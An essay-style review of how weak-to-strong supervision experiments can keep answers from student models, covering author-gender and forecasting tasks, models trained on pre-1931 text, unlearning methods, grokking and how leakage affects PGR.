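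Reinforcement learning has its own drawback as a way to create latent skills. The calculator program rewards the student only for correct products, so correctness may end up even more salient to this student than to one that learned from books. Weak labels might then work very well, but for a reason that wouldn't apply to tasks where no program can check the answer. Self-supervised learning avoids this problem because it doesn't mark outputs as right, but it is hard to see how a model could learn long multiplication that way without reading examples.

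An experimenter can reduce the problem by rewarding one use of the skill and testing another. For example, the student might be rewarded only for calculating products, while the weak supervisor labels statements about products as true or false. To reach the ceiling, the student would have to connect an ability it learned from rewards with the question of whether a statement is true, which it knew only from human text. A superhuman coding assistant would face a similar task if it learned to write programs by passing tests and people then asked it whether those programs were safe.

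## Tasks whose answers the model could not have read

An experimenter can choose a task whose answers the student could not have read, instead of changing how the student learned. There may then be no need to remove anything from the model. Nobody appears to have defended this in print as a general rule, but researchers have used it in several ways. Some choose a task at which models already outperform people, and others ask about events that have not happened yet. A third group trains models only on text from before a chosen date, which restricts the training data but does not require a search for particular documents.

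### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues tested ICM, their method for training a model on labels it generates itself, on a task where models are far better than people. The task was to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The posts came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, which records the gender each blogger reported. To measure human performance, they hired five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing.

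The annotators were about 60% accurate on 100 test pairs. A Llama model finetuned on correct labels reached 80.5%, and one finetuned on ICM's labels reached 79.7%. The models' lead of about 20 percentage points is much larger than the standard error of the human figure, which is about 5 points with only 100 pairs.

The researchers also used people as the weak supervisor, by putting human labels in the model's prompt. These did not bring out the model's full ability, which is unsurprising because there were only 48 labelled pairs and the human labels were 53.8% accurate. At that accuracy, each label conveys about 0.004 bits, so all 48 convey about 0.2 bits, less than the one bit needed to specify which of two opposite rules the model should follow. The result is therefore weak evidence about what thousands of weak labels could do. The success of ICM is also in some doubt, since Shrivastava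 and colleagues could not reproduce it on this task.

The corpus has been public since 2006 and researchers have used it widely, so Llama's training data may well include the posts with their authors' genders, or the original blogs with their authors' profiles. Wen and colleagues give reasons for worrying less about leaked labels, but these mostly concern their other tasks. Poor human performance shows that people can't work out the answers from the posts, but somebody may still have written the answers down. Posts published after the model was trained would be a safer test.

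The task excludes human demonstrations better than it excludes answers. People are bad at guessing who wrote a text, so the model can hardly have learned to do it well by reading their guesses. It more likely learned from the enormous amount of text that appears next to its author's name. If so, the skill is close to a latent capability, even though the model may have read some of the answers.

### Events after the training cut-off

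Forecasting, by contrast, withholds the answers but not human demonstrations of the skill. The result of next month's election cannot be in a model's training data, because nobody knows it yet. The skill may be, since people publish forecasts, explain how they use polls and past frequencies, and later discuss who was right.

Studies that use past events need more safeguards to keep the answers from the model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that a model's reported cut-off date can differ from its effective one. A model that can search the web may also find a page published after the event. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a forecaster on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, using several layers of filters to block pages published after each question's cut-off. The system in *FutureWorld*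 (2026) avoids the problem by collecting, each evening, questions that should be settled the next day. It stores the model's forecasts, adds the outcomes when they become available, and discards any question whose outcome it can't retrieve.

Training on outcomes improves forecasts. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27%, and the trained model outperformed one seven times its size. Afifi and colleagues' forecaster scored slightly better than the four frontier models they tested, with 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions. It also made fewer searches per attempt, 2.25 instead of 3.8, which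 suggests that training changed how it used evidence.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, though, all these forecasters would be ceiling models, because they were trained on outcomes, which are the correct labels. The student would have to train on a weaker model's forecasts instead, and no published study appears to have compared the two. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) comes closest. The researchers had a model write several forecasts of the same event, with its reasoning, and trained it to prefer whichever came nearer to the outcome, so the labels still depended on outcomes. They also trained a control model with randomised labels, to check that the gains came from learning from outcomes and not from exposure to extra information. A weak-to-strong version would need the same control, since a student that improves just as much with random labels has learned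 nothing from its supervisor's judgements.

### What chance does to PGR

Even a perfect forecaster can't know how a coin will land. If an event has a true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the same for every forecaster, because it comes from chance alone.

Suppose every test question has two possible outcomes, and one of them, the favourite, has a 70% chance of happening. The weak supervisor can't tell which outcome is the favourite, so it gives each one 50% and has an expected score of 0.25. The ceiling model gives the favourite 70%, for an expected score of 0.21, and the student gives it 60%, for an expected score of 0.22. Lower scores are better, so PGR is (0.25 − 0.22) / (0.25 − 0.21) = 0.75. Chance adds the same 0.21 to all three expected scores, so it cancels out of PGR. But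 it also limits the gap between the supervisor and the best possible forecaster to 0.04.

In a real test, chance can easily hide that small gap. With 265 questions, the favourite should win about 186 times. If it wins only 170 times, as would happen in roughly one test in fifty, PGR comes out at 1.1. The student then seems to have beaten the ceiling, but only because it was less confident and the favourites happened to lose more often than expected. Measuring the gap to within 0.001 would take more than 30,000 such questions, and more still if many of them depended on the same election or war.

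Noise also affects the ceiling model's training, because a single outcome is a poor guide to a probability. A 70% event is labelled either 0 or 1, and the squared distance between that label and the true probability averages 0.21. A weak supervisor whose forecasts are always off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of only 0.04. Outcome noise averages out over enough questions, whereas the supervisor's errors may not. But with few questions, a student trained on the supervisor's forecasts could outperform the supposed ceiling, and a PGR above 1 would be correct.

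Training for longer on the same outcomes may not help. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), it can push a model's forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Using more questions is a better remedy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on 100,000 questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. An experimenter could therefore measure PGR on forecasts reliably, but only with far more questions than an ordinary benchmark contains.

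### The 1911 test

If a model is trained only on old text, researchers can test it on later events and discoveries without having to wait for the answers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known proposal of this kind in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

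By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed lift could not tell gravity from acceleration. The mathematics of curved spaces was even older. The model would have many of the pieces of general relativity but not the theory that joined them, which is close to what defenders of withholding answers want.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model might work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not come up with the premises. The AI-written proofs of 2026 don't directly refute this, since he accepts that models can deduce theorems. An early attempt gave a pre-1900 model more help than the 1911 test would. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, that the independent researcher Michael Hla told his model about physical effects already observable at the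 time and about Einstein's lift. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

That failure is weak evidence about what a larger model could do. It also has little to do with supervision, because the test Hassabis proposes measures ability and has no weak supervisor. A researcher couldn't calculate a useful PGR from one discovery either, because a model either makes it or doesn't. A weak-to-strong version would need hundreds of later discoveries or events, and a weak supervisor to label proposed explanations or predictions as right or wrong.

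### Models trained on old text

Several groups have built models that could be tested this way. Ranke-4B, from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off dates of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev. Researchers can compare the models on the same question, such as one about an event from 1935, which falls after the cut-off dates of three models and before those of the other two.

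The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The researchers tested whether models like it could learn to program in Python, a language from decades after the cut-off, from a few example functions in the prompt. Even with 100 attempts per problem, they did far worse than models trained on web text, though performance improved slowly with model size. All their correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

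Here the model had seen neither the answers nor any human demonstrations of programming beyond those in its prompt. Levine and colleagues take the decoder as a sign that the model understood inverse functions, which it could have learned from old mathematics books. But the examples in the prompt were correct, so the test doesn't show what effect weak labels would have. The model's ability is also so slight that a ceiling model might barely outperform its supervisor.

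Larger models would help, but the amount of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current systems.

### What an early date removes

Limiting training data to text from before a certain date cannot remove a single skill in isolation. A 1911 cut-off would remove almost nothing relevant to the multiplication task, because school arithmetic books taught long multiplication well before then. The cut-off withholds answers only for tasks that arose later, and it also removes the methods and vocabulary for those tasks. A student model with a 1911 cut-off would have been trained on a great deal of text about honesty but none about software, so it would be a strange stand-in for an assistant that might lie about its code.

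Wording alone can also make a model score below its ability. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cut-off, and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. They selected items about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote some of them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. In a weak-to-strong test, modern wording could lower the score of a student trained on old text even if it has the skill being tested.

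Poor scanning also makes the comparison with modern models harder. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, and leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap on tests of knowledge. If weak labels worked better on the twin, the reason might be that its training text includes human demonstrations of the task, or that the text is cleaner.

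### How later text slips in

Keeping later text out of the training data is hard, though Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction". Their own model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list laws he had signed, and give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from a modern book with the wrong date, or from a new introduction to an old one. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library records gave the year each series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter.

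Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models about historical events from before and after the models' cut-offs. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that was not in the question, whether or not it got the year right.

| Model, after training to answer questions | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
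| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are partly due to poor recall, since TypewriterLM also missed four-fifths of the events it should have recalled. Still, leakage on this scale would barely change a PGR averaged over a thousand events. Leakage is a much greater danger for the 1911 test, where a single misdated physics textbook could reveal the answer.

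Researchers can't easily confirm a cut-off from the model's behaviour. One common check is whether the model gives a lower probability to text about later years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, tested this on histories that describe events year by year. The probability fell after 1840, but it also fell for other models of old text, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test. A fall in probability therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on text about the later events.

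Later knowledge can also leak in when developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's replies and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues instead built their training replies almost entirely from words in pre-1913 source passages. The supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment would need the same care, because a small model trained on modern text could pass on later knowledge through its labels.

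*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911, though much cheaper, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question.

### Whether such tasks resemble supervision

A more general objection is that suitable tasks are few and unlike the judgements supervisors will have to make. Guessing a blogger's gender has little in common with deciding whether a million lines of code are safe. PGR followed opposite trends on language tasks and chess puzzles, so a good result on blog posts might not carry over to code.

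The tasks are also unrepresentative because a record settles each question, even if nobody could have judged it correctly at the time. A blogger states their gender, an election produces a winner, or a later physicist publishes the theory. Supervisors may never get such a record of whether an assistant was honest. Where a record does arrive, developers can often train on it directly, as forecasting researchers already do, and they need weak labels only when waiting would take too long or be too dangerous.

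Some questions that arise in supervision, however, can be answered later. Leike's example of whether a human came to harm during an AI agent's actions is partly factual, and an investigation might settle it. An experimenter could also ask whether anyone will report a serious security flaw in a new program within a year. The answer would not be in the training data, and the question would call for judgement much closer to a code reviewer's than guessing about a blogger does.

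This proposal is a reconstruction, and its weakness is that a program with no reported flaws after a year may be safe or may have flaws that nobody noticed. If the missed flaws are the kind that human reviewers tend to overlook, the supposedly correct labels contain the same systematic errors as the weak labels. A student that learned to predict what people notice would then score better than one that learned to recognise safe code.

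## Whether answers can be removed while the skill stays

Everyone in the dispute assumes that an experimenter can distinguish a model's answers from its skills. This is easy in written text, where an invoice gives the result of a multiplication and an arithmetic book explains how to multiply. But a trained model stores both in the same parameters, and nothing marks which of them are used to recall a result and which help to calculate one.

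### What a correct output shows

Suppose an experimenter deletes every text that gives the product of 3,417 and 6,082, and the student still answers 20,782,194. The experimenter may have missed a copy, or the student may have multiplied, as it should be able to do if the aim was to leave the skill intact. The correct answer therefore doesn't show that the removal failed. A wrong answer wouldn't show that it worked, because the student may have lost part of the skill, or may still hold the answer but no longer give it when asked in that way.

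*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using unlearning to test whether AI systems can make discoveries. An experimenter would make a model forget a scientific result, along with all the knowledge that directly enables it, and then ask the model to derive the result from what remains. Success would suggest that the model can generate knowledge as well as retrieve it. But a model that hadn't fully forgotten the result could also succeed, so the experimenter needs another way to check that the result is gone.

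Judging by outputs alone can be very misleading. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. One version had trained on the whole collection, and the other on everything except 400 of the questions and answers. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether their replies revealed the facts in those 400 answers. The first version revealed them 98.25% of the time, but the second also revealed them 23.75% of the time, or on 95 questions, even though it had never seen them.

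GPT-4o had instructions to report a leak only if the model could not plausibly have given its reply without having seen the answer. The model had not seen the answers, so all 95 verdicts were wrong. Some answers were easy to guess, such as that no one had adapted a certain author's books for the screen. Others were less obvious, such as that a writer of inspirational romances had also tried historical fiction. Kim and colleagues think the model had picked up biases common to the invented profiles. Guessing how such a profile usually continues is a modest skill, but it produces correct outputs for items the model has never seen.

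### Telling recall from derivation

One check is to compare the removed items with fresh ones, which are equally difficult but whose answers were never in the training data. Suppose the student still recalls a fraction m of the removed answers, and works out the others with the same accuracy s that it has on fresh items. Its accuracy A on the removed items is then

A = m + (1 − m)s

so m = (A − s) / (1 − s). If the never-trained model supplies the value of s for the TOFU questions, the fully trained one recalled (98.25 − 23.75) / (100 − 23.75), or about 98%, of the facts.

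The check is less able to detect remembered answers when the student is good at deriving them. If a student gets 92% of the removed products right and 90% of the fresh ones, then m = 0.2, meaning it still recalls a fifth of the supposedly removed answers. But with 1,000 items of each kind, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so m could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly a half.

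A second approach is to alter the premises so that a remembered answer is wrong. The change has to affect the calculation itself. If the experimenter redefines "×" to mean "multiply and then add one", a student can recall 20,782,194 and add one. If the digits 3 and 4 swap meanings, the student has to calculate 4,317 × 6,082 instead, and remembering the old total doesn't help. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of this type, based on an invented language whose rules appear only in the prompt. Passing such a test is good evidence that the student derived the answer, but failing it is weaker evidence of recall, because a student that can multiply may still read the digits in the usual way.

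An experimenter can also change the student's written steps. If changing an intermediate product changes the final total to match, the student is probably calculating, but a total that stays correct suggests recall. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried something similar with questions that give one fact about an unnamed person and ask which of several other facts is true of the same person. They took 50 questions that the model Qwen3-8B had answered correctly after reasoning in writing, and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 63%.

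Some of that drop may come from selecting only questions the model had got right. More importantly, the step the model needed was to recall a name before it could recall the second fact. Needing written steps therefore shows that a model didn't have the final answer immediately available, but not that it reached the answer by reasoning. Answering without written steps doesn't prove recall either, because models can also combine facts without writing anything down.

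### Tracing outputs to training documents

The most direct method is to find out which training documents an output depends on, as Ruis and colleagues did with influence functions. For the mathematical questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread across documents, so one document stating that 7 − 4 = 3 and another stating that 3 × 7 = 21 together counted as an answer to (7 − 4) × 7. Even so, they found answers among the 500 most influential documents for only 7.4% of these questions with the smaller model and for none with the larger, far less often than for factual questions.

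Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in a random part of their sample, in documents outside the 500 most influential. The models could apparently have memorised these steps but relied more on other documents.

For most pairs of factual questions, a document's influence on one question did not predict its influence on the other. Across all 20 slope questions, by contrast, just 18 documents explaining the method appeared among the top 100 for the smaller model, and 8 for the larger. An experimenter could therefore delete the documents behind one fact with little effect on other facts, but deleting the documents behind one slope calculation would probably affect them all. Answers and skills seem separable, at least in the training data.

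The main weakness is that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were clearly relevant. They also tried control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning, and mostly found no such pattern. The method is impractical for checking a whole test because ranking all the pretraining data for a single question takes roughly as much computation as pretraining.

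### Answers that no document states

Deleting every document that states an answer doesn't always stop a model from learning it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and cities identified only by code names such as "City 50337". One of the coded cities was Paris, but no training example said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded ones, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. When asked which city a code name stood for, the finetuned models were right 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

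In another task, the model saw only inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. It could then write definitions for most of them, such as x + 14, and calculate inverses. It did worse on more complex functions, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt instead of finetuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. They conclude that the finetuned models probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and working them out when asked. A finetuned model asked about City 50337 may therefore simply recall that it is Paris.

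Withholding answers may not be enough, because a student might infer a product from related products during pretraining and store it. No document would contain the answer, so even a perfect filter would have nothing to delete. But when the weak supervisor's labels arrive, this student is in much the same position as one that read the answer on an invoice. Fresh items don't fully solve the problem, because the student may have inferred their answers too. An experimenter can make this less likely by choosing items that take many steps to work out, or by waiting until pretraining has finished to make up the facts they depend on.

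Later work has extended the finding beyond cities and functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models that had learned to behave in a certain way could infer what that behaviour was. It also reports that models trained on examples that agreed with reliable sources then learned more from those sources than from unreliable ones.

### When the withheld answers teach the skill

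A model may also need to see many answers before it learns how to derive others. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. Some training items stated single facts, equivalent to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Others combined two facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The researchers withheld some combinations and tested whether the model could complete them without intermediate steps.

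After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training items but had never completed more than 9.2% of the withheld combinations. It got almost all of them right after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the number of facts the model has to store. In one experiment, the training data contained about 38,000 single facts that also appeared in combinations, and about 274,000 combinations, or 7.2 per single fact. Memorising everything means storing about 312,000 items, while looking up one fact and then the other requires at most two copies of each single fact, or about 76,000 items. Training gradually shifts the model towards the method that stores fewer items, and does so faster when there are more combinations per single fact. With 18 combinations per fact, the model reached 96.7%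 on the withheld combinations before it had finished learning its training data.

An experimenter who deletes a few answers at random should therefore do little harm. Deleting most answers of one type is riskier, because it may remove the pressure on the model to derive answers rather than memorise them. It also matters which answers are missing. Wang and colleagues included some facts that never appeared in a combination, and even after 2 million steps the model showed no sign of being able to combine them.

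They traced this failure to the network's layers. The lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers the second, so the model needed an extra copy of any fact that came second. Nothing in training pushed it to store that copy for a fact that never appeared in a combination. The model could compare two entities, for example by age, even with facts it had never seen in a comparison. It looked up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each.

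*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) still describes the failure to combine separately learned facts as a primary weakness of standard transformers. But this concerns reasoning that a model does without writing anything down, and recent models usually reason in writing. *ShadowBench* questions require a model to combine two facts about an unnamed person. On questions about famous actors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.5%, compared with 99.1% when the questions gave the name. For little-known actors, its score fell from 78.4% with the name to 61.7% without it, and GPT-5.4's fell from 77.6% to 56.9%. The limits that Wang and colleagues found in small networks are therefore a poor guide to what a recent model can work out about well-known subjects, but combining facts about obscure subjects is still noticeably harder than recalling them.

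### Filtering the data or editing the model

An experimenter can remove answers before training, by filtering the data, or afterwards, by editing the finished model. Kim and colleagues' results can be used to compare the two, because their model that was never trained on the withheld facts is in effect a filtered one. The table shows how often each model revealed the 400 withheld facts. Indirect questions describe the author instead of giving a name, for example "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". RMU, NPO and gradient difference each train a model further to make it forget.

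| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Never trained on them | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| Edited with RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |
| Edited with NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| Edited with gradient difference | 0.00% | 2.05% |

RMU appears to work very well when tested with direct questions, but on indirect ones the RMU-trained model revealed almost as much as the original. It had evidently learned to avoid the facts when the author's name appeared, and often produced gibberish instead. NPO and gradient difference reduced how much the model revealed on both kinds of question, but they also roughly halved its score on questions about the other invented authors, whose details it was supposed to retain.

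All three edited models revealed less on direct questions than the model that had never seen the facts. That may be desirable for privacy, but it should worry an experimenter who wants to keep the skill, because a model that can no longer guess as well as one that never saw the facts has lost more than the answers. The experimenter should aim to match that model's score rather than reach zero.

Maharjan and Liu found a similar problem with knowledge of a real person. They tried to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk, using three methods, then asked it questions about him that didn't name him, all of which it had answered correctly before. It still got 58–69% right, and it named Musk in its reasoning on about 90% of the questions. A model that had lost the information could hardly have done that. However, two of the methods had only slightly reduced the overlap between its answers to direct questions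 and the correct ones, so they were weak tests of successful forgetting.

The evidence is less clear for little-known people. After editing, the model never named them in its reasoning but still answered 60–90% of the questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu attribute this to surviving links between the facts. Some of the correct answers could also come from inference of the kind Kim and colleagues observed. It is hard to tell how many without a copy of Qwen3-8B that was not trained on text about these people.

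Merullo and colleagues edited a model without specifying what it should forget. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's average error increases when its parameters change in a particular direction. Curvature is high in directions that many inputs rely on. It is low in directions that serve only one memorised passage, because changing them barely affects the average, although it may ruin that passage. They therefore removed the low-curvature directions from a few layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on each type of task.

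| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

This is the best evidence that an edit can remove memorised text and leave some skills nearly intact. But the edit damaged mathematics more than the recall of facts. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on the most common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The edit seems to separate widely used parts of the model from narrowly used ones, which is not quite the same as separating skills from answers.

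Filtering is the better choice for a weak-to-strong experiment when the experimenter has the resources to train a model from scratch. Some copies of the answers slip through, as they do with date cut-offs, and a model may infer what the filter removed, but the experimenter at least knows roughly what the student was trained on. An edited student may still contain the answers, and the experimenter must then finetune it, which could bring them back. Relearning tests on removed skills have shown that finetuning can quickly restore what an edit only suppressed, and Merullo and colleagues warn that memorised text may return in the same way. Kim and colleagues propose a program that checks a model's replies and rewrites any that reveal forbidden facts, but this would not help because it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

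Their comparison covers only facts about invented people that the model learned in finetuning. Facts from pretraining appear in many more documents, alongside everything else the model learns, so both filtering and editing are likely to be harder.

### Answers that are parts of skills

Some knowledge is hard to classify as an answer or a skill, even for an experimenter who could remove anything at will. One possible criterion is how many test items depend on it. A piece of knowledge works as an answer if deleting it affects only one item, and is part of the skill if deleting it lowers accuracy on many items, including ones that no document mentions. This criterion is a reconstruction, but it is related to the shared influence between questions that Ruis and colleagues measured and to the curvature that Merullo and colleagues measured in a model's parameters.

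In a test of one-digit multiplication, 7 × 8 = 56 is an answer. A student that has memorised the multiplication table already knows every answer in the test, so the experimenter has no new items with which to test for a skill. In a test of four-digit multiplication, 7 × 8 = 56 is part of the skill, because long multiplication uses it in millions of different products. Deleting it as a memorised answer damages the student's ability to multiply.

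The sheep problem may be an example of this damage. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost arithmetic because it had memorised the sums, or because it calculates them with precise machinery that it uses for little else. In either case, the edit removed something that the longer calculation needed. After editing a student to remove memorised products, an experimenter should therefore test both how many it can still recite and how accurately it calculates new four-digit products.

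A lemma is a statement that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result. Euclid's lemma, for instance, is that if a prime number divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. Mathematicians use it to prove that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, but it is also useful in many other proofs, so by the criterion of breadth it is part of the skill of doing number theory. A lemma whose only known use is to prove one theorem in one more line is very close to an answer, because a student that has memorised it has almost nothing left to work out.

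The procedure in *Unlearning as Ablation* doesn't distinguish between these two lemmas, since it removes whatever directly enables the target result. Removing Euclid's lemma would make the test stricter, but the student would have to rediscover a basic tool. That may be a fair test of scientific creativity, but a student without the lemma is an unrealistic stand-in for a superhuman system, because a superhuman mathematician would certainly know it.

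Proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the number 1, and that if it holds for any whole number, it also holds for the next. The technique is clearly part of a skill, because it works for a vast number of claims and doesn't reveal whether any particular one is true. But knowing that a particular open problem can be solved by induction helps only with that problem, and if finding the right technique was the hard part, it gives away most of the answer.

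A published proof usually contains both an answer and the skill used to reach it. If the test theorem can be proved by induction, an experimenter can delete every proof of it and keep other proofs that use induction. The student then knows the technique but has to discover that it applies. But a filter that searched only for statements of the theorem would miss a lecturer's remark that induction works on "problems like this one".

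A common criterion for diabetes is a fasting blood glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre, which doctors normally confirm with a second test. A student that knows this rule can correctly diagnose patients it has never read about, so by the definition used here it has a skill. But if the test items are glucose readings, the rule answers all of them. Even if the experimenter deleted every patient's record, the task would be as easy as if the diagnoses had leaked.

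Deleting the rule but keeping the records may not stop the student from learning the rule. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on only the inputs and outputs of functions, and the models learned to define those functions. A list of readings with diagnoses is the same kind of evidence. To keep the rule from the student, the experimenter would have to delete both the rule and the records, and the student would then be unable to make the diagnosis. For a task this simple, the experimenter can't usefully withhold the answers without also withholding the skill.

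In harder diagnoses, an experimenter can remove the answer and keep the skill. When a patient has several illnesses and conflicting test results, no single rule is enough for a diagnosis, so a doctor has to weigh many rules against one another. A student given every rule but not the diagnosis for that patient would still have to work it out. Judging code involves both easy and hard cases. A reviewer who knows the rule against building database queries from unchecked user input can reject some programs at a glance, but that rule helps little in deciding whether a million lines of code are safe.

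## Whether the choice changes measured results

On hard tasks, an experimenter can often withhold the answers from the student without removing the skill. This is useful only if weak labels work less well on a student that hasn't seen the answers, which would lower its PGR. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Researchers have compared tasks that probably leaked to different degrees, and have tried methods on data chosen to resist memorisation, but other factors changed too.

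### Language benchmarks and chat preferences

Burns and colleagues accidentally compared datasets that differ in how likely their answers were to have leaked into the pretraining data. Their 22 language datasets are public, so many of those answers had probably leaked. Their data on which chatbot replies people prefer belonged to OpenAI, so the recorded preferences are much less likely to have leaked. For the largest students, they report that PGR was often above 50% on the language tasks. On the preference data, it was usually around 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

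We would expect this pattern if leaked answers inflate PGR, but leakage does not predict the other results well. The image models reached PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42 without seeing any labels, and PGR on chess puzzles could exceed 40%. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and preferences among their open questions.

One possible cause is noise in the preference labels, which record opinions instead of facts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is pervasive in public preference datasets, and that people typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. However, purely random noise in the test labels doesn't lower PGR. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

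(1 − 2ε)a + ε

With ε = 25%, a supervisor, student and ceiling whose true accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90% appear to score 55%, 62.5% and 70%. PGR is 7.5/15 = 0.5, the same as without noise, though the smaller gap between supervisor and ceiling makes it harder to measure. Random errors in the ceiling model's training labels would, if anything, raise PGR by lowering the ceiling, but probably not by much. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting a quarter of the training labels reduced the average accuracy of a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, from 84.3% to 80.4%.

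Noise that follows a pattern is different because a model can learn it. Suppose the people who compared the replies shared a taste for a certain style of refusal, too subtle for the weak supervisor to learn. The ceiling model can learn this taste from their labels, but the student can't learn it from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 70%, with 4 of the 10 points coming from better judgement and 6 from this taste, then a student that recovers all of the better judgement has a PGR of only 0.4. The rest of the gap comes from a private preference, like the liking for poems about the sun, and not from leaked answers.

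The tasks also differ, since judging a reply to a long conversation has little in common with answering a short science question. The students differed too. The main preference result used a student at the level of GPT-3.5, while the main language result used GPT-4, and larger students had higher PGRs on language tasks.

Burns and colleagues raised PGR on the preference data to about 30–40% by first training the strong model on the text of the replies, then stopping the finetuning at the best point, which they needed correct labels to identify. The extra text contained no preference labels, so much of the original shortfall must have had causes other than missing answers. But stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and only about 5 on preferences, so some difference between the two kinds of task would remain if it were done on both.

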